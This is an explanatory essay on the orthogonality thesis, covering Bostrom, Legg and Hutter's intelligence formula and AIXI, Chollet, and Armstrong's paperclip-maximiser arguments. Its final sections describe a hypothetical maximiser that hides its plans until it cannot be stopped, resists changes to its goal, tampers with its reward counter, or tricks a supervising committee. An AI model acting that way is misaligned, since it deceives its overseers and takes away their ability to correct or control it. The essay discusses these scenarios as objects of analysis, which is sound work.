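# The orthogonality thesis and whether discerning goals is part of intelligence

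## The orthogonality thesis and three senses of discerning a goal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence does not, roughly speaking, determine its goals. An agent in this literature is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal or a program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". He pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at each point. The axes are at right angles to each other, which is what "orthogonal" means in geometry.

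The phrase "more or less" in the thesis allows for exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated set of desires, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means the claim is about logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving some particular goal to a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly every field) might still be hard in practice, even for engineers who already knew how to build it.

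Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which covers prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, but not judging whether the ends are good. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, illustrates this choice with a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call this person irrational. Economists generally would not, as long as the person's preferences are consistent and the person acts on them. Bostrom's notion is closer to the economists', but it also includes great skill at getting what one wants. He chose it because someone trying to foresee what a powerful machine will do needs to know how well it can pursue its goals, and a machine that fails a philosopher's test of reasonableness may be no less powerful.

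The orthogonality thesis could be false even if intelligence is, as Bostrom defines it, the ability to reach goals, whatever they are. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, explains how. An agent might be able to want something pointless for its own sake only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing the pointlessness, and that blind spot might also make it a worse planner. If so, the best planners could not have pointless goals. Defenders of the thesis deny that any such blind spot is necessary.

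A different objection is that the definition is too narrow. A being that finds excellent means to a worthless or misunderstood end seems to lack something. The critics think it lacks a part of intelligence, the ability to discern what matters and which problem to solve.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

Suppose that two neighbours, Ana and Ben, take up carpentry. Ana needs a table. Ben simply likes working with wood. The example comes, without the names, from *Orthogonality*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For Ana, carpentry is an instrumental goal, something she pursues only because it helps her to reach another goal. For Ben it is a final goal, which he pursues for its own sake. (Ana's table is presumably instrumental too, since she wants it for dinners with friends. The chain of reasons stops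 at whatever she wants for no further reason, but the table will do as a stopping point here.)

Writers on AI often express final goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent's goal is then to maximise the expected number, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ana gives 10 to having a table by Saturday and 0 to not having one. If she builds it herself, she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time, so building is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A shop delivers on time in 90 per cent of cases, so ordering is worth 9, and she orders. Ben gives 10 to a weekend at the workbench and 0 to a weekend away from it. For him, building is worth 10 and ordering is worth 0, so he builds.

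Ana and Ben may agree about every probability and be equally good at the arithmetic. They act differently because they assign different numbers to the outcomes. The thesis extends this separation of beliefs and skill from values to all possible minds. Ana's case also shows how easily an agent gives up an instrumental goal. She dropped carpentry as soon as the shop looked more reliable, but she still wanted a table. The thesis concerns final goals only. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that agents with quite different final goals will often share instrumental goals, because resources and self-improvement help with almost anything.

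### What is possible, what is likely and what training can produce

People use "orthogonality" for at least three claims: that any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible, that all pairings are equally likely, and that present methods of training AI can produce any pairing. Bostrom's thesis is only the first claim.

The possibility claim is that for nearly every level of intelligence and nearly every final goal, at least one possible agent has both. This makes it hard to refute by example. Arbital mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can pursue only goals defined over its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and could not easily have the goal of creating diamonds in the world. This does not refute the thesis as long as some other design could have that goal. Goals that no agent could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, do not count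 against it either.

"Possible" is still ambiguous, because a given pairing of intelligence and goal might have to be possible in every environment or only in some. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that the difference matters because of bargaining. An agent surrounded by powerful rivals that can partly see its goals may do better, even by its present goals, if it rewrites them so that the rivals will trust its promises. A more intelligent agent would spot more such opportunities, so intelligence does shape final goals in that kind of environment. The pressure disappears where one agent is far stronger than all the others. The paper therefore rejects the claim that every pairing is possible in every environment, but not the claim that each is possible in some environment, which is enough for the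 thesis on a modest reading of "in principle".

The likelihood claim is much stronger. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers slip from the possibility claim to this one, partly because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have meant only that neither logically implies the other, and in a reworded poll 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the polls show little except that the wording confuses people. In probability, "uncorrelated" suggests independence, meaning P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal), so we would learn nothing about an agent's goals from how intelligent it is. Even under independence, all goals would be equally likely only if they were spread evenly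 over agents to begin with, and nobody has shown that they are.

There are reasons to expect some relationship between intelligence and goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several, the plainest of which is that nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life and will try to build it. Bostrom himself thinks it is probably easier to build a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi than one with human-like values, which also implies that some goals are likelier than others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the most alarming scenarios highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is evidence about minds with an evolutionary history, and it bears much more on which goals are likely than on which are possible. *No Strong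 Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) explicitly separates the two questions. It accepts that a brilliant agent with a silly goal is possible, but denies that the goal would survive competition and self-modification. It predicts that the surviving agents would value intelligence itself, which may not be good for humans.

The training claim differs because it depends on particular methods. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds partial support for it in reinforcement learning, a method in which developers write a rule that scores a system's behaviour (the reward function) and adjust the system until it earns high scores. Dung argues that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, provided rewards are frequent enough to learn from. Even a large and sophisticated model, for example, will learn to pursue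 a high score in a video game. Dung leaves open whether a system trained on an arbitrary reward function could also acquire broad real-world competence. He also assumes that the reward function determines the trained system's goal, which others dispute. *Orthogonality* makes no such claim for the thesis, because any given way of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

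These distinctions matter because the thesis is a premise in a well-known argument that superintelligent AI could be dangerous. In the reconstruction in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), the other premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The possibility claim adds only that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not be bound to want the right things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly notes that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. As *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini) stresses, the degree of danger depends on the goals that future systems will actually have. Assessing it therefore requires evidence about which goals are likely and about training.

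### Three senses of discerning a goal

The charge that Bostrom's definition leaves out discerning goals is also ambiguous, because "discerning goals" can mean judging relevance, interpreting an assigned goal or reflecting on final goals. For example, a hospital director might tell the doctor who runs the emergency department to "reduce waiting times".

She has to judge relevance, which means picking out the facts that bear on the goal she already has. These include when most ambulances arrive, how long the laboratory takes to do a blood test, and how many beds are free upstairs. She sees that these matter without having to consider and rule out the colour of the curtains and thousands of other irrelevant facts.

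She also has to interpret the goal, which means working out what the director wants done. The instruction does not specify which waits to shorten or what may be sacrificed to shorten them. If the hospital measures waiting from the moment of registration, she could lower the figure by telling the reception desk to register people later. She could also turn away the patients whose cases take longest. Both would satisfy the director's words, but she knows that the director wants neither. Bales and colleagues compare the danger of over-literal machines to the story of King Midas, who is ruined when his wish is granted to the letter. A bad outcome of this kind is a failure of discernment if the doctor misunderstands what the director means, but not if she understands and does not care.

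Reflection on final goals is harder to illustrate, because instrumental reasoning often looks similar. Suppose the doctor finds that shorter waits have led to hurried examinations and missed diagnoses, and goes back to the director to argue against the target. She is judging an instrumental goal by a final one, her patients' health, which she never doubted. Good instrumental reasoners do this all the time. She reflects on her final goals when she asks whether the things she cares about for their own sake are worth caring about. For example, she may always have wanted to lengthen her patients' lives however much pain it caused them, and may now come to think that this was a mistake.

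Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes judging relevance, since nobody can plan without some sense of what bears on the plan. It also includes interpreting an assigned goal, insofar as that means predicting what another person would approve of. Reflection on final goals has no obvious place in the definition. So even a good argument that intelligence requires judging relevance does not show that it requires reflection on final goals. A second doctor in the same post, whose only final goal is promotion, might see at once what affects the queue and understand the director's wishes better than the director does. Neither skill requires him to ask whether promotion is worth a life's effort.

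Müller and Cannon try to close this gap by asking why a machine that can realise what is relevant would not also realise that reflecting on its own goals is relevant. A defender of the thesis can reply that things are always relevant to something, such as a goal, and that questioning the wish for promotion does not help the ambitious doctor get promoted. Dung makes a similar reply but concedes that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its final goals. It might still have no motive to change them, because a change would usually be a loss when judged by its current goals. The critic therefore has to show both that intelligent agents would revise their final goals and that the revisions would tend in a particular direction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), pictures an agent's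 changing goal as a path through the space of all goals. On the orthogonality thesis, the path could come to rest at most points in that space. If there is one true morality that every superintelligence would discover and obey, the path could come to rest at only one point. Häggström notes that the number of resting points could also lie anywhere in between, in which case designers would have some choice over the final goal, but only among those points.

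Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the word only for pursuing a goal as given and calls the questioning of goals "wisdom", so a machine could have one without the other. Someone who accepts these definitions can agree with Bostrom about intelligence and with his critics about what a mind needs. But the definitions don't settle whether a machine without wisdom in this sense would be any less capable.

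Defenders of the thesis, including Bostrom, Dung and Stuart Armstrong, hold that an agent skilled at reaching goals could have almost any final goal. *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong's paper, argues for a narrower version of the thesis. Philosophical critics such as Müller and Cannon answer that a machine able to escape human control would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities, and that this includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. Enactivists, who see cognition as the activity by which a living being brings forth a world that matters to it, doubt that intelligence and goals are separate enough to be combined.

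## Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to define intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals. Their definition is close to Bostrom's, but they turned it into a formula, so one can check which kinds of discernment raise an agent's score.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and find three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features into one definition, on which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition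 does not mention learning or understanding because an agent will need them anyway to succeed in many environments.

A few of the 70 definitions differ from the rest. The AI researcher H. Nakashima, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to process information properly when nobody has specified in advance what "properly" means, so the system has to acquire the criteria as it goes along. A formula based on his definition would have looked quite different from Legg and Hutter's. They accept that no definition is objectively correct, though they think some are more concise, precise and general than others.

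### The formula and the ideal agent

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two coins, and it earns a dollar if it is right and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices can do better by changing its guess.

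They chose rewards because they wanted to be able to test any agent, including one without language. A trainer cannot explain to a dog what it should do, but can give it a treat when it does it. The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible. What earns the reward differs from one environment to the next, and the agent has to find out. Its overall score is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π)

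π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose its next action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

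K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short loop will print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a very high one, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

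Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average, even if it sometimes ends badly. They imagine a man who points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes has won the note every time. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it.

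The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had designed some years earlier. AIXI begins by giving every environment a probability in line with its weight. As observations and rewards come in, it drops the environments that they rule out and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. Before each action it works through all the possible futures in all the remaining environments, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and even with K in hand the calculation would be hopelessly long. (AIXI-tl, the design mentioned earlier, is a version with limits on computing time and program length.)

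For the same reason, an agent's exact score cannot be calculated. Legg and Veness looked for a practical test to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that approximations to AIXI, though still impractical, suggest that the score can rise steadily with more computing power and data.

### Three agents in three environments

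Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Any real environment would need a far longer program.) Agent A has mastered the simplest environment and does badly in the others. Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and good in the other two. Agent C understands all three environments better than A or B and plans better too, but it only wants to turn the lights on its display blue. It gets a little reward by accident.

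| Agent | Reward in environment 1 (weight 1/2) | Reward in environment 2 (weight 1/4) | Reward in environment 3 (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0875 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.575, B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, and C scores far lower. A ranks first even though B does better in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average (0.7 against 0.5).

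### Goals that come with the environment

C's score is odd if intelligence is supposed to be separate from goals. On Bostrom's definition, C is the most intelligent of the three, and it would beat the other two if blue lights earned rewards. It comes last here because every environment includes a rule for giving rewards, and only rewards earned under that rule add to the score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the extreme case, a twin of AIXI that predicts and plans just as well but gets the lowest possible score because it tries to get as little reward as possible.

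Legg and Hutter were aware that this arrangement is artificial. They write that in humans the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment, but they made it part of the environment to keep things simple.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes rewards from AIXI. The environment sends only observations, and a utility function assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. The mathematics works for any continuous utility function, roughly one where a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines the whole history's value. AIXI could therefore pursue blue lights as expertly as it pursued reward. Armstrong uses AIXI in his defence of the orthogonality thesis.

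AIXI still starts with a utility function and never examines it. No part of its calculation concerns whether blue lights are worth wanting. Legg and Hutter keep the reward outside the agent's control because a perfect agent that could set its own reward freely would always give itself the maximum. They compare this to taking drugs, and it would make the agent's score meaningless.

Judging relevance raises an agent's score. An environment may contain much structure that doesn't affect the reward, and an agent that quickly sees which parts matter will earn more reward than one that studies everything. Something like interpreting an assigned goal also raises the score. Nobody tells the agent what the task is, so it has to infer the task from the rewards, a little as the emergency doctor has to work out what the hospital director wants. Legg and Hutter note that animal tests share this feature,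 which makes the results hard to interpret. A rat that fails may be unable to solve the problem, or it may not have understood what the problem is.

When critics complain that the formula leaves out consciousness or creativity, Legg and Hutter answer that any such quality counts if it affects performance in some well-defined environment, and is irrelevant to building powerful machines if it does not. The same would apply to reflection on final goals. For example, an agent might get more reward by reconsidering a habit it had come to treat as an end in itself. But an agent that decided on reflection that the reward was not worth having would lose points, however good its reasons.

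### Which environments count

A beat B only because of the weights. If the weights were reversed, rising from 1/8 to 1/2, B would win by 0.6625 to 0.3125. Whoever picks the weights therefore largely decides which problems an intelligent agent ought to be good at. Because each environment includes its own rule for reward, the weights favour simple goals as well as simple surroundings. A program that rewards pressing a button is much shorter than one that rewards running a hospital well. C earns the least in all three environments, so it comes last whatever the weights are, unless someone adds an environment that rewards blue lights.

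Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid human bias by basing the weights on computation, which does not belong to any culture or species. However, the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so they have to fix a "reference machine". Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. They knew that the ranking of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

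Leike and Hutter proved that without such a restriction, for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI is the best agent only under the weights it uses itself, and it is easy to construct weights under which it is nearly the worst. Suppose that in some environment the first action AIXI would choose leads to no reward ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum. If we give it a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

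Bad weights can also make AIXI itself perform badly. Suppose they make it very confident that any departure from a certain routine will end all reward for ever. It will then stick to the routine as long as the reward is tolerable, and so never learn that this belief is false. Leike and Hutter call such weights a dogmatic prior. If the routine is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and the others wrongly, AIXI will go on being right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

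Leike and Hutter regard the machines in these proofs as unnatural, and nobody would use them to measure anything. But there is no agreed account of what makes a machine natural. We could insist on machines that need only a short program to imitate some standard machine, but then we would have to justify the standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds the condition that machines in any acceptable class must not put arbitrary weights on other machines. This narrows the choice but does not settle it, so for now the ranking of agents depends partly on a human judgement about which machine to start from.

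Another doubt is whether the measure should favour simple environments at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is a rule for choosing between explanations of the world we are in. It is less obvious why success in simple worlds should count for more than success in complicated ones, which may be more like ours.

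### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can make a system very skilled at a task even if it is helpless with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two people who know equally little about a board game reach the same standard, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, they are equally skilled, but by his definition the one who learned faster is more intelligent.

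Chollet considers only a human range of tasks, so his definition doesn't need a sum over all computable environments. His accompanying test, ARC-AGI, consists of abstract puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation. But somebody still has to choose the tasks. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object that Chollet takes the space of human tasks for granted, despite long-standing criticism of the same assumption in human intelligence testing.

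Chollet's definition does not require a system to find its own problems either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that whether a system sets any goals for itself makes no difference to the definition. Agent C would do no better here than on Legg and Hutter's formula, since it would not try to solve the puzzles.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a correction from biology. It divides the skill a system gains by the data, energy, development and time it used to learn, then multiplies the result by the system's viability, meaning how well it maintains the conditions of its own existence. A less capable system that maintains itself could then outrank a far more capable one that depends on others for its upkeep. The experimenter still has to specify in advance what counts as viable.

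### Whether intelligence should include questioning goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of tasks. They use the term "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. Someone can hold this view and still reject the orthogonality thesis, as the earlier argument about blind spots showed.

They start from the fact that people use "intelligent", like "healthy", both to describe and to praise. Anyone who defines such a word has to decide what is good, and Legg and Hutter did so when they left out the choice of goals. A different definition could include the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing. A machine intelligent in this sense would form its own opinion of the goals people gave it, and might refuse them. Whether we want machines like that or completely obedient ones is, they say, a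 question of values.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues look for a model in the philosophy of John Dewey, who saw democracy as a kind of social intelligence. On this view, people who solve a social problem well argue about which end to pursue as well as finding the best means to it. One example is community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had housework to do. Such a group could be very efficient at reaching its members' goals and still be working on the wrong problem.

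This is a reasonable argument about what kind of machine to build, but it does not show that a machine which cannot question its goals would be less powerful. Refusing a goal is also not a sign of discernment in itself, since Agent C ignores its environment's goal in favour of blue lights. To count a thoughtful dissenter as intelligent and C as a fool, the new definition would need a standard for which goals are worth pursuing. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis will say that intelligent agents could disagree about that standard too. But a standard is easy to find in the forestry case, because the women can say what they need.

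Another objection is that there is no single thing to measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, use "realism" for the view that intelligence is one universal capacity by which we can compare any two systems. They count AIXI, Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's puzzles as realist. Pluralists think intelligence consists of many capacities, each tied to a certain kind of agent in a certain setting.

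Desert ants, for example, find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have gone and in which direction. In a forest this would work badly, and an animal would do better to use landmarks. To a realist, these are two solutions to the same problem of finding a good path. Pluralists reply that only an outside observer sees one problem here, because what problem an animal has depends on what the animal is and where it lives. (Enactivists make a related complaint, that AI researchers treat problems as given.)

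If the pluralists are right, we should not have added up A's results in the three environments. We could say only that A does better in one of them and B in the other two. But Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. Every surviving species has abilities that suit its surroundings, so every species would be intelligent in its own way, and the word "intelligent" would no longer distinguish anything from anything else.

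Test results from AI systems do not settle the dispute. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models (the programs behind chatbots) like people sitting a set of intelligence tests. Among 19 models with scores on five standard tests, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in humans. This appears to support realism, but on a set of four tests the figure dropped from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived. The later group contained only four models, and the high figures arose partly because newer models were better at everything. All the tests also set the task, so their results cannot show whether skill at choosing tasks goes along with skill at solving them.

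A defender of Legg and Hutter can grant much of this and keep the formula, because a definition can be useful without capturing the everyday word. Under the physicist's definition of work, for example, a person who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and nobody treats this as an objection to physics. Legg and Hutter themselves write that a machine with a high score would be powerful and flexible whether or not we call it intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues similarly about Chollet, doubting that the everyday notion comes down to efficient learning but insisting that AI research needs a workable definition. Bostrom had the same sort of reason for his own definition of intelligence.

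This reply is sound as long as nobody switches to the everyday sense of "intelligence" partway through an argument. AIXI gets the highest possible score without being able to reflect on its final goals, whatever we call the score, but it does not follow that AIXI has everything a mind needs. AIXI can also consider every possible environment before each move, which no real machine can do. The formula therefore does not settle whether a machine with limited time and memory would need some ability that AIXI does not need in order to score highly.

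## The paperclip maximiser

AIXI does not need to reflect on its goal, but it does need unlimited computing power. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis think skill and goals can be just as independent in machines that could really exist. Their standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who give a superintelligence this goal through a design mistake. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal.

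The maximiser could understand what people want from it. Bostrom suggests in the same paper that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. A maximiser with this skill would know that its programmers never wanted the Earth turned into factories, but it would use that knowledge only to make more paperclips, perhaps by hiding its plans until nobody could stop it. It could be excellent at two of the three kinds of goal-discernment, judging relevance and interpreting an assigned goal, and still have no reason to give up paperclips.

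A mind with such a silly goal could still plan well, as an example from Arbital illustrates. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips each plan would produce and looking for a plan that produced many. We would remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, and there is no obvious reason it would answer them any worse.

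The example shows that making paperclips is workable as an instrumental goal. But people who took the aliens' money would keep all their other final goals, and a critic can say that their good sense depends on those goals. The critic then has to explain what would go wrong in the planning of a mind whose final goal was paperclips. Armstrong gives the most detailed argument that nothing has to go wrong.

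### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong begins by admitting that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence, which Bostrom had already mentioned, and goals that are too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function as an intelligent being. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, using "intelligent" in much the same sense as Bostrom. He informally counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals.

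The first step concerns agents that could exist in theory. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward, and AIXI would then pursue that goal supremely well. Since nobody can build AIXI, Armstrong imagines asking a being like AIXI to design an agent that could exist in our world. If the designer wanted paperclips, it would design the most effective paperclip-making agent that our world allows. The designer can be impossible because the argument only requires that the agent it designs could exist.

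Armstrong argues that anyone who says no efficient real-world agent could have a certain goal G must also say that the designer would fail to create one, despite all its resources. A human society would also have to fail, even if it badly wanted to design such an agent and had a million years to do so, and no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

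One weak point in this step is the word "measurable". An AIXI that gets a reward for each paperclip on a counter maximises the reward, so if it could tamper with the counter, that would work as well as making paperclips. Armstrong leaves problems of measurement aside, so the step supports strange goals about signals better than it supports strange goals about the world.

The story about the designer also cannot establish the conclusion by itself. If efficient agents with goal G are impossible, then no designer, however clever, can make one. Armstrong acknowledges this when he notes that most of the strong claims follow from the first and only illustrate its strength. The story therefore depends on what we find believable. Most people will find it hard to believe that a determined society would fail for a million years to build a paperclip maximiser, but a critic who thinks that intelligence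 requires worthwhile goals has already accepted something just as surprising.

Arbital also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason not to generalise from human minds, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. But the number of minds doesn't help if the property is impossible, just as having infinitely many whole numbers doesn't make any of them the largest.

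In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it a very wide range of goals. This is trivial for designs with a separate utility function, because programmers can replace it. Neural networks and human beings have no such part, so he bases his argument on the variety of human goals, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He argues that we could build an AI with any goal that even one person has had. The clearest case would be a digital copy of that person's brain.

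Designers could then push the goals further, perhaps by taking a charity worker devoted to saving lives in distant countries and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Armstrong calls this more speculative, and it does assume that one can replace one goal in a mind with another without damaging the rest, which enactivists deny.

Armstrong also proposes a design that needs no surgery, based on how people act under threat. People with a gun to their heads will put great effort into filling in papers, walking dogs or putting sharks into tanks, and the gun does not make them any less intelligent. The design puts the gunman and the victim into one program. A simple part counts the paperclips and punishes or erases the rest of the program if there are too few. The rest is a human-level AI whose overriding goal is its own survival. The whole program then makes paperclips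 with human-level skill.

By Armstrong's informal test, the program as a whole has paperclips as a goal, but the part that thinks wants only to survive and makes paperclips to do so. He expects that a humanlike part would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors, but this is a guess about psychology. Without that guess, the example still shows that an intelligent machine can devote its behaviour to making paperclips. That is enough to predict what the machine will do, but it does not settle whether a thinking agent can value paperclips for their own sake.

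The third step extends the result to superintelligent AI. Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable here, because a superintelligence would have to come from some process, such as repeated self-improvement, that might favour certain goals. He distinguishes "incompleteness", in which no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories, from "convergence", in which all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but critics usually have convergence in mind.

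Armstrong's case against convergence combines the first two steps. A superintelligence with goal G is possible, and so is a builder with goal G, human or artificial. The builder will want its successor to share the goal, since otherwise the successor may not achieve it. Convergence would require nearly all such builders to fail, including those who knew about the danger and did everything they could to avoid it. Frequent mistakes by builders would not explain this, because we would then expect their successors to have all sorts of goals, while convergence requires them to have similar ones. Armstrong concedes that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that superintelligences cannot have some types of goal.

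He also asks us to imagine an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips could ask it how many paperclips each possible action would produce, then take the action that would produce the most. Together, the AI and the Oracle would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must think that Oracles are impossible too.

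If the human-level AI doesn't think of the right questions, it could ask the Oracle which ones would lead to the most paperclips. A stronger objection to the argument is that an Oracle may not be possible without goals of its own that affect what it looks into and how it answers. Armstrong would reply that every planner must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that it would be odd if this general skill vanished whenever the goal changed.

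In a similar proposal, a committee of human-level AIs supervises the superintelligence. Armstrong admits that this works only up to a point, because a machine far beyond the human level might trick any committee. He thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of agents that people could build, but he does not regard it as proved.

### Why the maximiser keeps its goal

The third step assumes that agents try to preserve their goals. Suppose somebody invites the maximiser to want thumbtacks instead. It would judge the change by its current criterion, the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a million paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. It would be glad of the switch afterwards, because it would then be counting thumbtacks, but it has to decide while it is still counting paperclips.

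*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) calls this tendency goal integrity. Omohundro (2008) had predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The same reasoning applies to good goals. In Arbital's version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die and expects that they would if he took it.

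Bostrom called the point elementary in 2003, but limited it to agents with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives, plans and ideals, and may have no top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom also listed several exceptions. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth.

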